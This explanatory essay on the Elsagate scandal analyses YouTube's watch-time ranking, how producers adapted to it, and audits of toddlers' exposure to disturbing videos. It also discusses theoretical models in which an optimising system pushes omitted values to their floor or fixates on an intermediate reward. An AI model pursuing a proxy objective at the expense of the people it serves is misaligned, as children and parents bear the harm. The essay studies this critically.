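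YouTube's public explanations are less technical. Its undated guide to recommendations lists appeal, meaning whether viewers choose a video when it is offered, and engagement, which includes how long they watch. The dentist example uses the same two quantities. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described the aim as long-term value to the viewer. In an interview quoted by PPC Land, Beaupré said "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable" and gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Beaupré also said that no signal has a fixed weight, so time spent may count for more on a television and a like for more on a phone. The interviewer was another YouTube employee, and PPC Land notes that Beaupré gave no supporting data.

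Together these disclosures suggest that watch time is still an important part of what the ranking system optimizes for, but no longer all of it. Outsiders can't tell how large a part it is.

### The producer's arithmetic

The ranking formula brought some channels huge audiences, and advertising turned those audiences into income. A video pays for its producer when

V × R / 1,000 > C

where V is the number of views that earn money, R is what the producer receives per thousand views after YouTube has taken its share, and C is the cost of making the video. V can be smaller than the number under the video. Since August 2026, for example, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame but still pays only for what it calls engaged views.

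The rates for the Elsagate channels aren't public, so we can set R at $1 per thousand views to keep the arithmetic simple. If a day of filming in costume costs $1,000, the skit needs a million views to break even. The early Webs and Tiaras video with 279 million views would have brought in $279,000, enough to pay for 279 days of filming, so one such hit could cover the losses on many failed videos.

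The same calculation gives much lower earnings for the crudest videos. Most of the excrement and sexual skits that Tubefilter looked at had only tens of thousands of views. At $1 per thousand views, a video with 50,000 views would earn $50, barely enough to cover the costumes. So there is little sign that shocking content was especially profitable. But the formula did not penalize it either, and a producer who could make videos for almost nothing might still try it.

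Cheap labour made larger operations possible. If each member of the 100-person team behind Super Zeus TV cost $300 a month, the team would need 30 million views a month across all its channels to cover that. Davey Orgill's family channel got two-thirds of that number in 48 hours.

Many of the genre's oddities make sense as ways to get more views or lower production costs. Leaving out dialogue does both, since the producer saves on scripts and voice actors and can reach children in any country. A worldwide audience may bring in less revenue per view, because advertisers pay less in some countries than in others, but the extra views are still worth having when a video costs so little to make.

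Copying a character saves the cost of inventing one and brings an existing audience, since a toddler who knows Elsa from the film will recognise her in a thumbnail. Counterfeiters also avoid the licence fee that a legitimate studio has to pay, unless the character's owner finds out and acts.

Titles such as the row of hashtags on the false Peppa Pig took a few seconds to type and could help the software connect a new video with popular ones, an effect Bridle described in 2018. Tubefilter's 2017 guide recommended that producers use a great thumbnail and a great title, because a video can't earn any watch time until somebody clicks on it. In September 2012, after testing the effect on watch time, YouTube began letting more of its partners upload custom thumbnails.

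Running several near-identical channels is the cheapest tactic, because uploading an existing video again costs almost nothing and nearly everything the second copy earns is profit. If YouTube closes one channel, the others keep earning. When toddlers move from one copy to another, a program that looks for videos people watch together also becomes more likely to recommend the copies alongside each other.

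A channel that got ahead could also stay ahead for reasons unrelated to quality. Zhao and colleagues warn that people click on a video partly because it is at the top of the list, and that a system trained on those clicks will count them as evidence that viewers liked it. Their correction, which estimates and removes the effect of a video's position, raised engagement by 0.24% in live tests. They published this work two years after the Elsagate scandal and called the wider problem an open question.

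C covered only the producer's own costs, so frightening a child added nothing to it, and official penalties added little. At $1 per thousand views, the owner of the fined Vietnamese channel could have covered the $1,340 penalty with about 1.3 million views. Demonetising a channel is a bigger threat because it sets R to zero, but YouTube first has to notice the channel. Generative AI has since reduced C much further.

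### Did YouTube Kids use the same ranking?

YouTube has not disclosed what the YouTube Kids recommender optimised for in 2017 or what it optimises for now. The papers by its engineers describe the main service, so they don't establish that the children's app ranked videos by expected watch time.

YouTube's guidance for parents doesn't give the target either. An algorithm was already choosing the recommended videos in the app's first year, according to *How does a child discover videos in YouTube Kids?* (2015), a blog post that copies the help text of the time. But neither that text nor Google's more recent help page, *Recommended videos on YouTube Kids*, explains how the app orders them.

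Press coverage from the time doesn't settle how YouTube chose which videos to recommend to children. Nextgov's *The Algorithm That Makes Preschoolers Obsessed With YouTube* (2017), reprinted from The Atlantic, attributed the videos in the YouTube Kids app to "YouTube's recommendation algorithm", which suggests that the app and the main site shared one system. It listed region, gender and age among the inputs. Another copy of the article mentions only search history, viewing history and "other data". Neither version states what the algorithm was optimized for.

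Some evidence suggests that the two systems differed. YouTube tells parents that a "specially trained algorithm" helps to select the videos on the app's home screen. This could be a separate ranking model, or a filter that removes unsuitable videos before the usual ranking.

YouTube Kids most likely reused much of YouTube's main recommender on a filtered catalogue. Building a second system would have been expensive, and a child's viewing record offers little to rank by except which videos they chose and how long each one played. This is a guess, and YouTube could easily confirm or correct it.

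Even on the main site, the published formula isn't enough to work out how well any particular Elsagate video scored, because YouTube has not released the videos' click-through rates or average viewing times, or the share of their views that came from recommendations. Its engineers also said in 2016 that they were constantly adjusting the ranking objective, so it may have been different a year later. YouTube argues that lurid material reduces viewing in general, and reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. That result may not hold for young children, because it came from the platform's general audience, and adults know how to find something else when they dislike what they see.

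## Was the system given the wrong objective?

The formula that YouTube's engineers published in 2016 ranked videos by expected watch time, not by whether they were good for children. That objective could explain Elsagate, but four other explanations also fit the basic story, and more than one of them could be true. We would expect each to leave different evidence in the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
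|---|---|
| Watch time was a poor proxy for a child's good | Changing what the ranking rewards would change what children see, even if nothing else changed |
| The ranking learned from the child, although the parent's judgement mattered | Likes and satisfaction surveys would help little, and the problem would shrink wherever an adult chose the videos |
| Producers adapted to the ranking | New videos would copy whatever was doing well, and would change when the ranking did |
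| YouTube enforced its rules and labels badly | Videos that plainly broke the rules would stay up for years, then disappear quickly once staff looked for them |
| Young children are drawn to taboo and fright | Disturbing videos would get more views than suitable ones of the same kind, under any ranking |

Strictly speaking, only the claims about watch time and about whose judgement the ranking learned from describe a misspecified objective. The other three could all be true of a platform with a well-chosen objective.

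### When a target leaves something out

A proxy that leaves something out may do no harm. If children had watched suitable cartoons the longest, a ranking based on minutes watched would have promoted those cartoons. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission causes harm.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a target that mentions only some of them. All the features draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. It keeps raising the features in its target for as long as it can.

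They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the target is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a feature in the target, so it would not yet have settled.

The lowest possible value may still be tolerable, so disaster is guaranteed in the model only if two more conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is usually the case when each feature brings less and less benefit as it grows. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Then, for any bad outcome, a low enough floor on that feature guarantees that the machine produces one at least as bad.

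Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in its objective. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two they choose.

A children's video producer faces a similar trade-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a producer has ten units of effort to divide between attention devices, such as famous characters and constant action, and suitability, such as a script that a three-year-old can follow. If *a* is attention and *s* is suitability, then a + s = 10. Let the benefit to the child be

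benefit = 4√a + s

Because of the square root, each extra attention device helps less than the one before. Suitability can also fall below zero if the video contains something harmful, such as the giant needle in the counterfeit *Peppa Pig*. The example assumes that harmful material holds attention, so each point of suitability below zero adds a point of attention. The ranking counts only *a*.

| Attention | Suitability | Benefit to the child |
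|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 36 | −26 | −2 |

A producer with a worthy but dull video helps the child by adding a few attention devices. The best split is 4 for attention and 6 for worth, but the ranking keeps rewarding attention beyond that point. If the platform keeps out everything harmful, the producer stops at 10 for attention and 0 for worth. The child is then worse off than with the best split, but still better off than with the dull video. The child would be better off with no video only if the producer can push worth far below zero.

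The damage depends on how far the platform's enforcement lets suitability fall, so a weak filter and a bad objective each increase the harm the other does.

Giving suitability a little weight in the ranking would not fix this example. If each point of suitability counted for half a point of attention, the producer would still gain half a point from every swap. Watching is a step towards whatever good a video does a child, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a related result about machines that get some reward for such intermediate steps. In its example, a reward one-twentieth the size of the one for the real goal is enough to keep the machine at the intermediate step permanently, because reaching the goal commits it to a very long wait afterwards.

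YouTube kept the same target for years. In 2012 it set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016, according to the Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of a 2019 Bloomberg investigation. At a 2017 conference, someone asked Paul Covington, one of the engineers who had published the ranking formula, how they decided what to aim for. He replied that "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric", referring to a separate division of YouTube, and that the engineers then increased it.

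Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by revising the target regularly, as long as the machine doesn't change the world faster than they can react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. On YouTube, producers adapted much faster than the company changed its goal. Davey Orgill's family channel took off within about three weeks, while the billion-hour goal stayed in place for four years.

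### Producers who compete for the ranking

A recommender can't alter a cartoon, so the supply of suitable videos gets worse only if producers change what they make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a contest between creators.

Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks are the cheaper way to do it. In one version of the model,

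engagement = quality + tricks

viewer's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

where *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit of a video that nobody put any effort into. The platform recommends the most engaging video that gives the viewer a benefit of at least zero. Viewers refuse anything worse.

This refusal protects viewers to some extent. If *t* and α are both 1, a creator who uses three units of tricks must add two units of quality to keep the audience. So the videos with the most tricks also tend to have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in tweets that 1,730 Twitter users had rated, and found that angrier tweets got slightly more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the feeds ranked by engagement. This is weak support because they used favourites to measure quality, and favourites are themselves a form of engagement.

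The model's results are less reassuring for viewers, because ranking by engagement can leave them worse off than picking videos at random. If tricks cost nothing and all viewers have the same tolerance, creators who are ranked by engagement compete by adding tricks until the viewer's benefit is exactly zero. If the platform picked videos at random, creators would have no reason to use tricks or invest in quality, and the viewer's benefit would be α, which is 1 in this example. When viewers differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them.

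The model also implies that when all viewers have the same tolerance, making tricks harder lowers the quality of what people watch, because creators put more of their effort into them. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform may improve quality by publishing its ranking metric, which saves creators the work of figuring it out. If that is right, YouTube's decision to publish its formula in 2016 may not have been a mistake, even though producers studied it.

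All of this depends on viewers leaving when a video is bad for them, which toddlers often don't do. One way to represent a toddler is to set the tolerance *t* to 10, so that the viewer stays even if a creator uses ten units of tricks and adds no quality. But *t* also determines how much tricks hurt the viewer, so the toddler would count as barely harmed. If the toddler stays like a viewer with a tolerance of 10 but is harmed like one with a tolerance of 1, the same video has a benefit of −9. Adults' willingness to leave limits how bad a successful video can be for them, and small children have much less of this protection.

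### Viewers who keep watching

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop the assumption that people watch only what is good for them. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Like the host, the platform in their model tries to make its users happy but can see only what they do.

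Each viewer in the model has two selves. The impulsive one reacts to the current video and, with probability *p*, moves straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The far-sighted self gets value from the videos for a while, and after each one it wants to continue with probability *q*. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place. If each video is worth *v* to the far-sighted self while its interest lasts, and the best alternative use of the time is worth *W*, then

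expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session but reduces its value, because the viewer spends the extra time on videos that the far-sighted self no longer wants. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, for example:

| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Better | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
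| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | −5 |

The better content and the content that is harder to stop watching both produce sessions of eight videos, although the first is worth 8 to the viewer and the second is worth nothing. A platform that judges content by session length can't tell them apart.

An adult would never watch the 13 videos in the bottom row, because their far-sighted self would expect a visit to leave them worse off and would stay away. Viewing would fall suddenly to zero, which would at least warn the platform that something was wrong.

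A two-year-old has no far-sighted self to decide whether to open YouTube. A parent comes closest to filling that role, but may not have seen the videos and may judge the tablet by whether it allows time to cook dinner. The child could watch all 13 videos, and the platform would record its longest session.

Parents who do see the videos can behave much as the model predicts. Patrick Copeland, a former Google director, found that YouTube had recommended his daughter a clip showing a sexualised Snow White and a horse engaged in a sexual act. He blocked YouTube entirely. But the ranking system gets this signal only when an adult happens to be looking, and a block on the whole site gives little indication of which video prompted it.

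### Checking the explanations against the record

The idea that small children simply prefer disturbing videos has the weakest support. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) found in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* that, among Elsagate-related videos, suitable ones had substantially more views than disturbing ones. This fits Tubefilter's earlier finding about the crudest costumed channels.

The comparison has weaknesses. Papadamou and colleagues were collecting data in late 2018, after YouTube had removed many of the worst channels, including Toy Freaks, so some of the most popular disturbing videos were probably missing. View counts also don't show how many children watched. Phil Ranta, whose company represented Webs and Tiaras, thought that one child might watch the same video 50 times, according to a copy of a 2017 Verge article on The Verge Today. But these problems would have to be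 very large to support the claim that fright drew the crowds.

University of Michigan Medical School's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches* mentions research suggesting that many young children seek out videos outside the child-friendly categories. That may help to explain the horror-game cartoons of 2022, but it explains much less about a three-year-old who can't type and tapped an innocent picture of Peppa Pig.

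The view counts are also evidence against a common version of the watch-time explanation, in which YouTube's ranking favoured disturbing videos because they held children's attention. If that were generally true, the disturbing videos should have had more views than the suitable ones. It is more likely that the ranking took no account of suitability. Producers had to pay for a suitable script and someone to check it, and the ranking did not directly reward them for doing so. In the producer example, this would mean that giving up suitability mostly saves effort, and that letting it fall below zero adds much less attention than the table assumes. We would then expect many careless videos and fewer horrible ones, most of them with modest audiences, which is roughly what people found.

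YouTube has described a similar pattern in videos about the Earth's shape. People upload far more videos claiming that it is flat than saying it is round, but the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average.

There is good evidence that the ranking could quickly change what children watched. In early July 2019, YouTube changed its software to help users find "quality family content". Daily Herald's *YouTube overhauled its algorithms for kids' content amid FTC talks*, another Bloomberg reprint, reports that one creator's traffic fell by 98% in three days. Views of *Woolly and Tig*, a British series about a girl and her toy spider, rose by 156% in a month. Several channels of the kind that Bridle had criticised lost more than a quarter of their views. Traffic varies for many reasons, and YouTube would not discuss individual channels, but children's tastes can't have changed that much in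 three days. The company evidently had a powerful tool that it could have used earlier.

It is harder to show that watch time in particular was at fault. A YouTube spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*). The worst of the scandal came a year after that change, so either the change was too small to matter, or satisfaction was also the wrong thing to measure for these viewers.

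Several things suggest that the system was measuring the wrong thing. Laura June's daughter loved the counterfeit *Peppa Pig* that alarmed her mother. Papadamou and colleagues found that disturbing videos had a larger share of likes than suitable ones. They suspect somebody manipulated the likes to improve the videos' ranking, though small children pressing buttons could also have contributed. Either way, a system that learned from likes would have learned to favor disturbing videos. Even a survey that perfectly measured the toddler's enjoyment would have failed, because parents don't judge a video only by whether their child enjoys it.

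Producers also adapted, copying popular formats within weeks. Papadamou and colleagues found that the disturbing videos used many of the same tags as suitable ones. After the 2019 change, the consultant Melissa Hunter noticed a surge in garish nursery-rhyme videos and thought their makers had found "a chink in the armor". YouTube said the surge was unrelated to its update.

Not everyone who exploited the software was competing for views in the way Immorlica and colleagues assume. The Week's *Does 'Elsagate' prove YouTube is too big to control?* repeats a report that pranksters from the message board 4chan had spliced pornography into children's shows and got the results past YouTube's systems. A better ranking target would have reduced the audience for such videos but not removed the motive for making them.

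The evidence of poor enforcement is the most direct. A former employee told Bloomberg that disturbing children's videos were an "open secret" inside YouTube. Another said fewer than 20 people worked on the team overseeing content policy at the end of 2017. A former executive said lawyers had advised employees who weren't moderators not to search for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken the company's legal position. These sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else and said it had since expanded the team.

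YouTube's response to pressure supports the former employees' account. After newspapers covered the story, it removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels, according to Franz, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026). Franz complains that outsiders had to point the videos out. Even so, by May 2019 only about a fifth of the disturbing videos that Papadamou and colleagues had identified by hand were offline, although the average video in that group was 942 days old. YouTube did not yet require the "Made for Kids" label, which would in any case have depended on the honesty of the people making the fakes.

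But poor enforcement partly resulted from what the company was trying to achieve. Before leaving Google in 2016, privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. YouTube's policy head received the proposal, and the company turned it down. Former employees told Bloomberg that managers ignored such warnings for fear of reducing engagement. A company with a different goal would probably have hired more reviewers.

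The ranking system did have the wrong objective, although the usual account of the problem is too simple. The system didn't aim to recommend suitable videos, and it learned from viewers who couldn't judge whether a video was suitable. This left filters, backed by too few people, as the only protection for children, and producers could earn money from any video that got through.

This diagnosis measures the system against what is good for the child. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow that a machine may act for its user, its designer or the company that owns it, and these can want different things. The ranking succeeded by YouTube's own measure, because the company reached its watch-time goal of a billion hours. Francis Irving, a computer scientist and critic of YouTube, told Bloomberg that the system was "not a disastrous failed algorithm" and made a lot of money. But advertisers froze their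 spending in November 2017, so watch time had also left out something that mattered to the company.

### Could YouTube have recognised the bad videos?

One might object that a better objective would have changed nothing. Even if YouTube had set its software to maximise the well-being of three-year-olds, the software would still have needed a way to tell a good dentist cartoon from a bad one. On this view, the problem was the software's inability to recognise bad videos, not the objective it was given.

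Disturbing videos were difficult to recognize. Papadamou and colleagues concluded that none of the information attached to a video, such as its title, tags or view count, clearly showed whether it was disturbing. Software that examined the pictures also had limits. Reza Zadeh, whose company sold video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw in 2019 that computer vision was good at detecting nouns but "we suck at verbs and adjectives". Both *Peppa Pig* cartoons contain a pig and a dentist, but they differ in what the dentist does to the pig.

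YouTube also had trouble defining quality. It never explained what it meant by "quality" in the 2019 update, and the change hurt some creators who thought they were providing it. Nathan Laud, a British animator whose cartoon songs were meant to be educational, lost about 80% of his daily views, and YouTube's support staff told him everything was "working as intended".

But a platform can use a recogniser that is often wrong to rank videos. Recommending a harmless video less often is a less serious mistake than deleting it, so a platform can act on weaker evidence when it ranks than when it removes. In 2019 YouTube began to do this with misinformation and other borderline content. Human evaluators rated videos using written guidelines, and YouTube trained a model on their ratings to rate the rest of the platform. YouTube says that in the United States, watch time on such videos from recommendations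 outside people's subscriptions fell by 70%. Zunger had proposed a similar approach at least two years earlier. Immorlica and colleagues make a similar suggestion for quality in general, which a platform often can't observe directly. It could estimate quality from occasional feedback, which for toddlers would have to come from adults.

A children's service also needs only enough good videos, so it doesn't have to recognise every bad one. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 videos of 12 minutes each, about the median length of the videos watched by the two-year-olds in Woods and colleagues' study. That is 200 hours of viewing. The University of Michigan Medical School mentions research in which many children aged eight and under averaged about an hour a day on video-sharing sites. At that rate, the list would last more than six months without a repeat, and it might last much longer because toddlers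 like repeats. One reviewer working six hours a day, five days a week, could watch all of it in about seven weeks.

Before YouTube Kids launched in 2015, several people inside YouTube argued that it should offer only hand-picked videos, but they lost the argument. YouTube reconsidered the idea after the scandal. Engadget's *YouTube reportedly considered screening all YouTube Kids videos* describes a team of 40 employees, code-named Crosswalk, and a proposal to screen every video aimed at children under eight. The plan got as far as a draft press release before Susan Wojcicki, then the chief executive, dropped it.

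An approved list gives the people who compile it a lot of power, and a new animator might wait months for a review. Screening everything aimed at children under eight would also have taken far more work than approving 1,000 videos. These were reasons to hesitate, but they concern workload and openness. YouTube still had a way to recognise a suitable cartoon, since a person can do it by watching.

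The objection is stronger for the main YouTube app, which most of the toddlers in Woods and colleagues' study used. Nobody could have hand-picked its entire catalogue, and adults wouldn't have wanted a hand-picked one. YouTube couldn't have protected a three-year-old watching on a parent's account without first working out that the viewer was a young child.

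## How often did recommendations lead to unsuitable videos?

In the best-known estimate, Papadamou and colleagues found a 3.5% chance that a toddler following YouTube's recommendations would reach an inappropriate video within ten clicks. Their study was an audit, which tests a recommender from outside by recording what it offers. Outsiders need audits because only YouTube can see what its software shows each child. The figure describes the main YouTube site after the removals of late 2017, and it is probably too low.

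### Collecting and labelling the videos

The researchers took 64 search phrases, such as "spiderman kiss elsa", from the titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/ElsaGate and kept the first 30 results for each. They added the videos from 33 channels that forum members had accused of publishing disturbing material. For comparison, they searched for 83 phrases from a forum about full-length cartoons, drew 8,391 videos at random and took 500 of the most popular videos in five countries. In total, they had 12,097 starting videos. A program then collected the top ten recommendations for each video, the top ten for each of those, and so on for three steps, which added about 845,000 more videos.

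Two of the researchers and a student from a group of 76 labelled each video in a smaller set by hand. In the final set of 4,797 videos, 1,513 were suitable for toddlers and 929 were disturbing, meaning they were aimed at toddlers but had unsuitable content. Another 419 had adult content and were not aimed at toddlers, and 1,936 were harmless but of no interest to a toddler.

The labellers often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is

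κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Papadamou and colleagues report a κ of 0.60 for all the labellers and 0.69 for the two researchers. With categories of these sizes, chance alone would produce agreement about 31% of the time, so 0.60 means that two labellers agreed on roughly 72% of the videos.

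They also defined "disturbing" broadly. The definition covered child abuse and graphic nudity, but also injections, scary characters and anything else aimed at toddlers that would be rated PG or higher as a film. Disney's *Frozen* is rated PG, so many of the 929 videos may have been much milder than the counterfeit *Peppa Pig*.

The hand labels give an estimate that doesn't depend on any software. The researchers picked 1,000 videos at random from the search results for ordinary children's phrases, such as "tom and jerry episode". Of the 961 that received a label, 47 (4.9%) were disturbing. This rate covers only search results, so it doesn't show where the recommendations led.

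### What the classifier found

There were too many videos to watch all 845,000, so the researchers trained a classifier on the ones they had labelled. It used each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, such as views and likes, but not the video itself. Papadamou's later thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), explains that adding 45 frames from each video made the classifier less accurate and took more than 50 times as much computation to train.

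The classifier assigned the correct label, out of four, only 64% of the time. The researchers then merged the labels into two, "inappropriate" for disturbing and adult videos and "appropriate" for everything else, and accuracy rose to 84.3%. Labeling every video "appropriate" would have been 71.9% accurate. They ran the two-label version on all the videos they had collected.

| Starting point | Videos | Flagged as inappropriate |
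|---|---|---|
| Elsagate phrases and channels | 233,337 | 1.05% |
| Other children's phrases | 154,957 | 0.45% |
| Random videos | 481,907 | 0.72% |
| Popular videos | 10,974 | 0.25% |

The random videos had a higher rate than the ordinary children's videos because "inappropriate" includes material that was only ever meant for adults.

The researchers also counted how often recommendations led from appropriate videos to flagged ones, and the reverse. In the Elsagate group, 0.64% of the recommendations beside appropriate videos led to flagged ones. Beside flagged videos, the share was 3.3%, about five times as high. In the other children's group, the shares were 0.26% and 4.5%. So a child who had already reached a flagged video was more likely to be offered another, but over 95% of the recommendations beside flagged videos still led to ones that the classifier considered appropriate.

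These counts also suggest that the recommender did not favour the flagged videos. They made up 1.05% of the Elsagate group but received 0.69% of its recommendations, and in the other children's group they made up 0.45% and received 0.27%. This is weak support for the view that YouTube's ranking mostly did not depend on suitability, because the classifier missed many disturbing videos, and those may have received a different share of the recommendations.

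### Ten clicks from a search

To imitate a toddler, a program searched YouTube for a phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random, then followed ten randomly chosen recommendations in a row. It did this 100 times for each phrase. For the Elsagate phrases, the researchers first removed any inappropriate words so that the search itself would be harmless.

With these cleaned phrases, 3.5% of the walks included at least one video that the classifier flagged. With the other children's phrases, such as "learn colors for kids", 1.3% did. The higher figure therefore applies to a toddler whose search includes characters popular with Elsagate producers.

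The earlier counts offer a rough check. If every click has the same chance *r* of leading to a flagged video, and the clicks are independent, then

chance of at least one in ten clicks = 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰

*r* is 0.645% for the Elsagate group, which gives 6.3%, and 0.259% for the other children's group, which gives 2.6%. The percentages from the walks were about half as high in both cases.

One reason for the gap in the Elsagate group is that its videos came partly from uncleaned phrases, including "minnie mickey pregnancy", and from the accused channels. But the other children's phrases were the same in both tests, so there must be another reason, probably that the flagged videos were clustered. The program reached most of the flagged videos it found at the first step of a walk, and later steps added fewer and fewer. For *Peppa Pig* phrases, 2.3% of walks had reached a flagged video by the first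 step and 2.9% by the tenth. A child who saw no flagged video at the start was usually moving away from them, which the formula doesn't allow for.

This pattern also suggests that search was a large part of the problem. The risk per click seems to have fallen once viewers moved from search results to recommendations.

A chance of 3.5% sounds small, but children watch YouTube many times. Over 30 sessions, the chance of at least one flagged video is

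1 − 0.965³⁰ = 66%

or 32% at the lower rate of 1.3%. At the 12-minute median length that Woods and colleagues found for toddlers' videos, ten videos last about two hours. Thirty sessions would then take about two months for a child who watches an hour a day.

The 66% figure is right only if sessions are independent, and they aren't, because what a child watches in one session affects what YouTube offers in the next. If one child in 30 met a flagged video in every session and the others never did, the average rate would still be about 3.5%, but only 3.3% of children would be affected. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, with fewer affected children than the formula suggests and more sessions with flagged videos for each of them.

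### Counting something rare

Suppose 1% of videos are bad, and a classifier detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 videos, 100 are bad, and the classifier flags 90 of those along with 495 of the 9,900 good videos. Only 90 of the 585 flagged videos, or about 15%, are bad. Counting every flagged video as bad would give a rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

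Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Good videos are so much more common than bad ones that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the bad videos do. A test set can hide the problem if it contains unusually many bad videos. In the set that Papadamou and colleagues labelled, 28% of the videos were inappropriate.

The classifier's test results suggest that this should have been a serious problem. The researchers report an accuracy of 84.3% and a recall of 89%. Recall is the share of videos of a given kind that the classifier labels correctly, and the published scores fit together only if this one is an average over the two kinds. If *d* is the detection rate for inappropriate videos and *f* is the false-alarm rate for appropriate ones, then

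0.281d + 0.719(1 − f) = 0.843

[d + (1 − f)] / 2 = 0.89

The solution is a detection rate of nearly 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 22%. At that false-alarm rate, the classifier should have flagged more than 50,000 videos in the Elsagate group, but it flagged 2,447.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers used a stricter threshold outside the test. This type of classifier gives each video a probability of being inappropriate, and researchers choose how high that probability must be for a video to be flagged. Papadamou and colleagues don't report their threshold. The thesis gives a threshold of 0.7 for a different classifier that detects pseudoscience, but none for this one. The test videos were also harder to classify than average, since many came directly from Elsagate searches, but that seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

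The researchers checked by hand the 338 videos that the classifier flagged during the random walks and found that 84.6% were disturbing. This largely removes the worry about false alarms.

A strict threshold avoids false alarms but lets more disturbing videos through. In the same hand check, the researchers watched 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had passed as appropriate. They found that 1.6% of them, about five videos, were disturbing, and present this as a small error. At that rate, the classifier apparently missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten times the 286 it caught.

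Because this calculation rests on only five videos, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%. Even at 0.5%, the classifier missed about three disturbing videos for each one it caught. If the missed videos were spread evenly, a child watching ten videos would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one of them at the 1.6% rate, or 5% at the 0.5% rate. These chances would be lower if the missed videos were clustered. Still, the 3.5% figure is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, at least under the researchers' broad definition of "disturbing".

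### How long the videos stayed up

By May 2019, a fifth of the disturbing videos had gone offline. YouTube may have acted against fewer than that, because 9.65% of the suitable videos had gone offline too.

Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022), in *YouTubers Not madeForKids*, looked up the same videos in mid-2021 and found that 58.8% of the disturbing ones were still available. YouTube had closed 28.5% of the channels that had posted at least one of them. The earlier check implies that about 146 suitable videos were offline in 2019, but this one found only eight missing two years later. Uploaders can make hidden videos public again, but it would be odd if so many had, so one of the counts may be wrong.

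### Real viewers and YouTube Kids

The audit did not cover YouTube Kids, because YouTube provides no way for outside programs to collect the app's videos. The app filters its catalogue, so the rate there was probably lower, but nobody can calculate how much lower from these results. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) found that even on TikTok's version for under-13s, 83% of the videos were not directed at children, and a few were inappropriate.

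The program also had no viewing history. It collected recommendations through YouTube's interface for developers, which reflects the similarity between videos and the behaviour of users in general, but not one child's habits. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers 23 studies of problematic content and YouTube's recommender, four of them about content unsafe for children. Fourteen found that the recommender helped lead viewers to such content, seven had mixed results and two found that it did not. Most of these studies had a similar weakness, as only four of the 23 took personalisation into account.

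Toddlers also don't click at random the way the program did. A child who likes bright, strange thumbnails might come across more disturbing videos than the program found, and one who always picks the same cartoon character might come across fewer.

Viewing records avoid these problems, although they don't show whether a child reached a video through search, a recommendation or a parent. Woods and colleagues examined videos that two-year-olds had recently watched. Of those they could judge for negative behaviour, 5.7% showed severe forms, such as violence, and another 16.2% showed milder ones, such as vanity or brief unsafe behaviour. Violence was so rare that they dropped their plan to count it separately. They collected the records between 2022 and 2024, so their results describe a later YouTube than the one Papadamou and colleagues studied.

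Woods and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which three-quarters of children had watched at least one video with problematic content. The two results differ partly because one counts videos and the other counts children. If 5.7% of videos are bad, a child who watches ten independently chosen videos has a 44% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The studies also used different definitions, and a broader definition could easily account for the rest of the difference.

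The problem can look even larger when measured by thumbnails. *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* (Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,880 thumbnails from searches for 12 terms popular with children and found that violent or frightening images were common. Children see many thumbnails for every video they open, so the study measures exposure that neither the random walks nor the viewing records capture.

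### Short videos on three platforms

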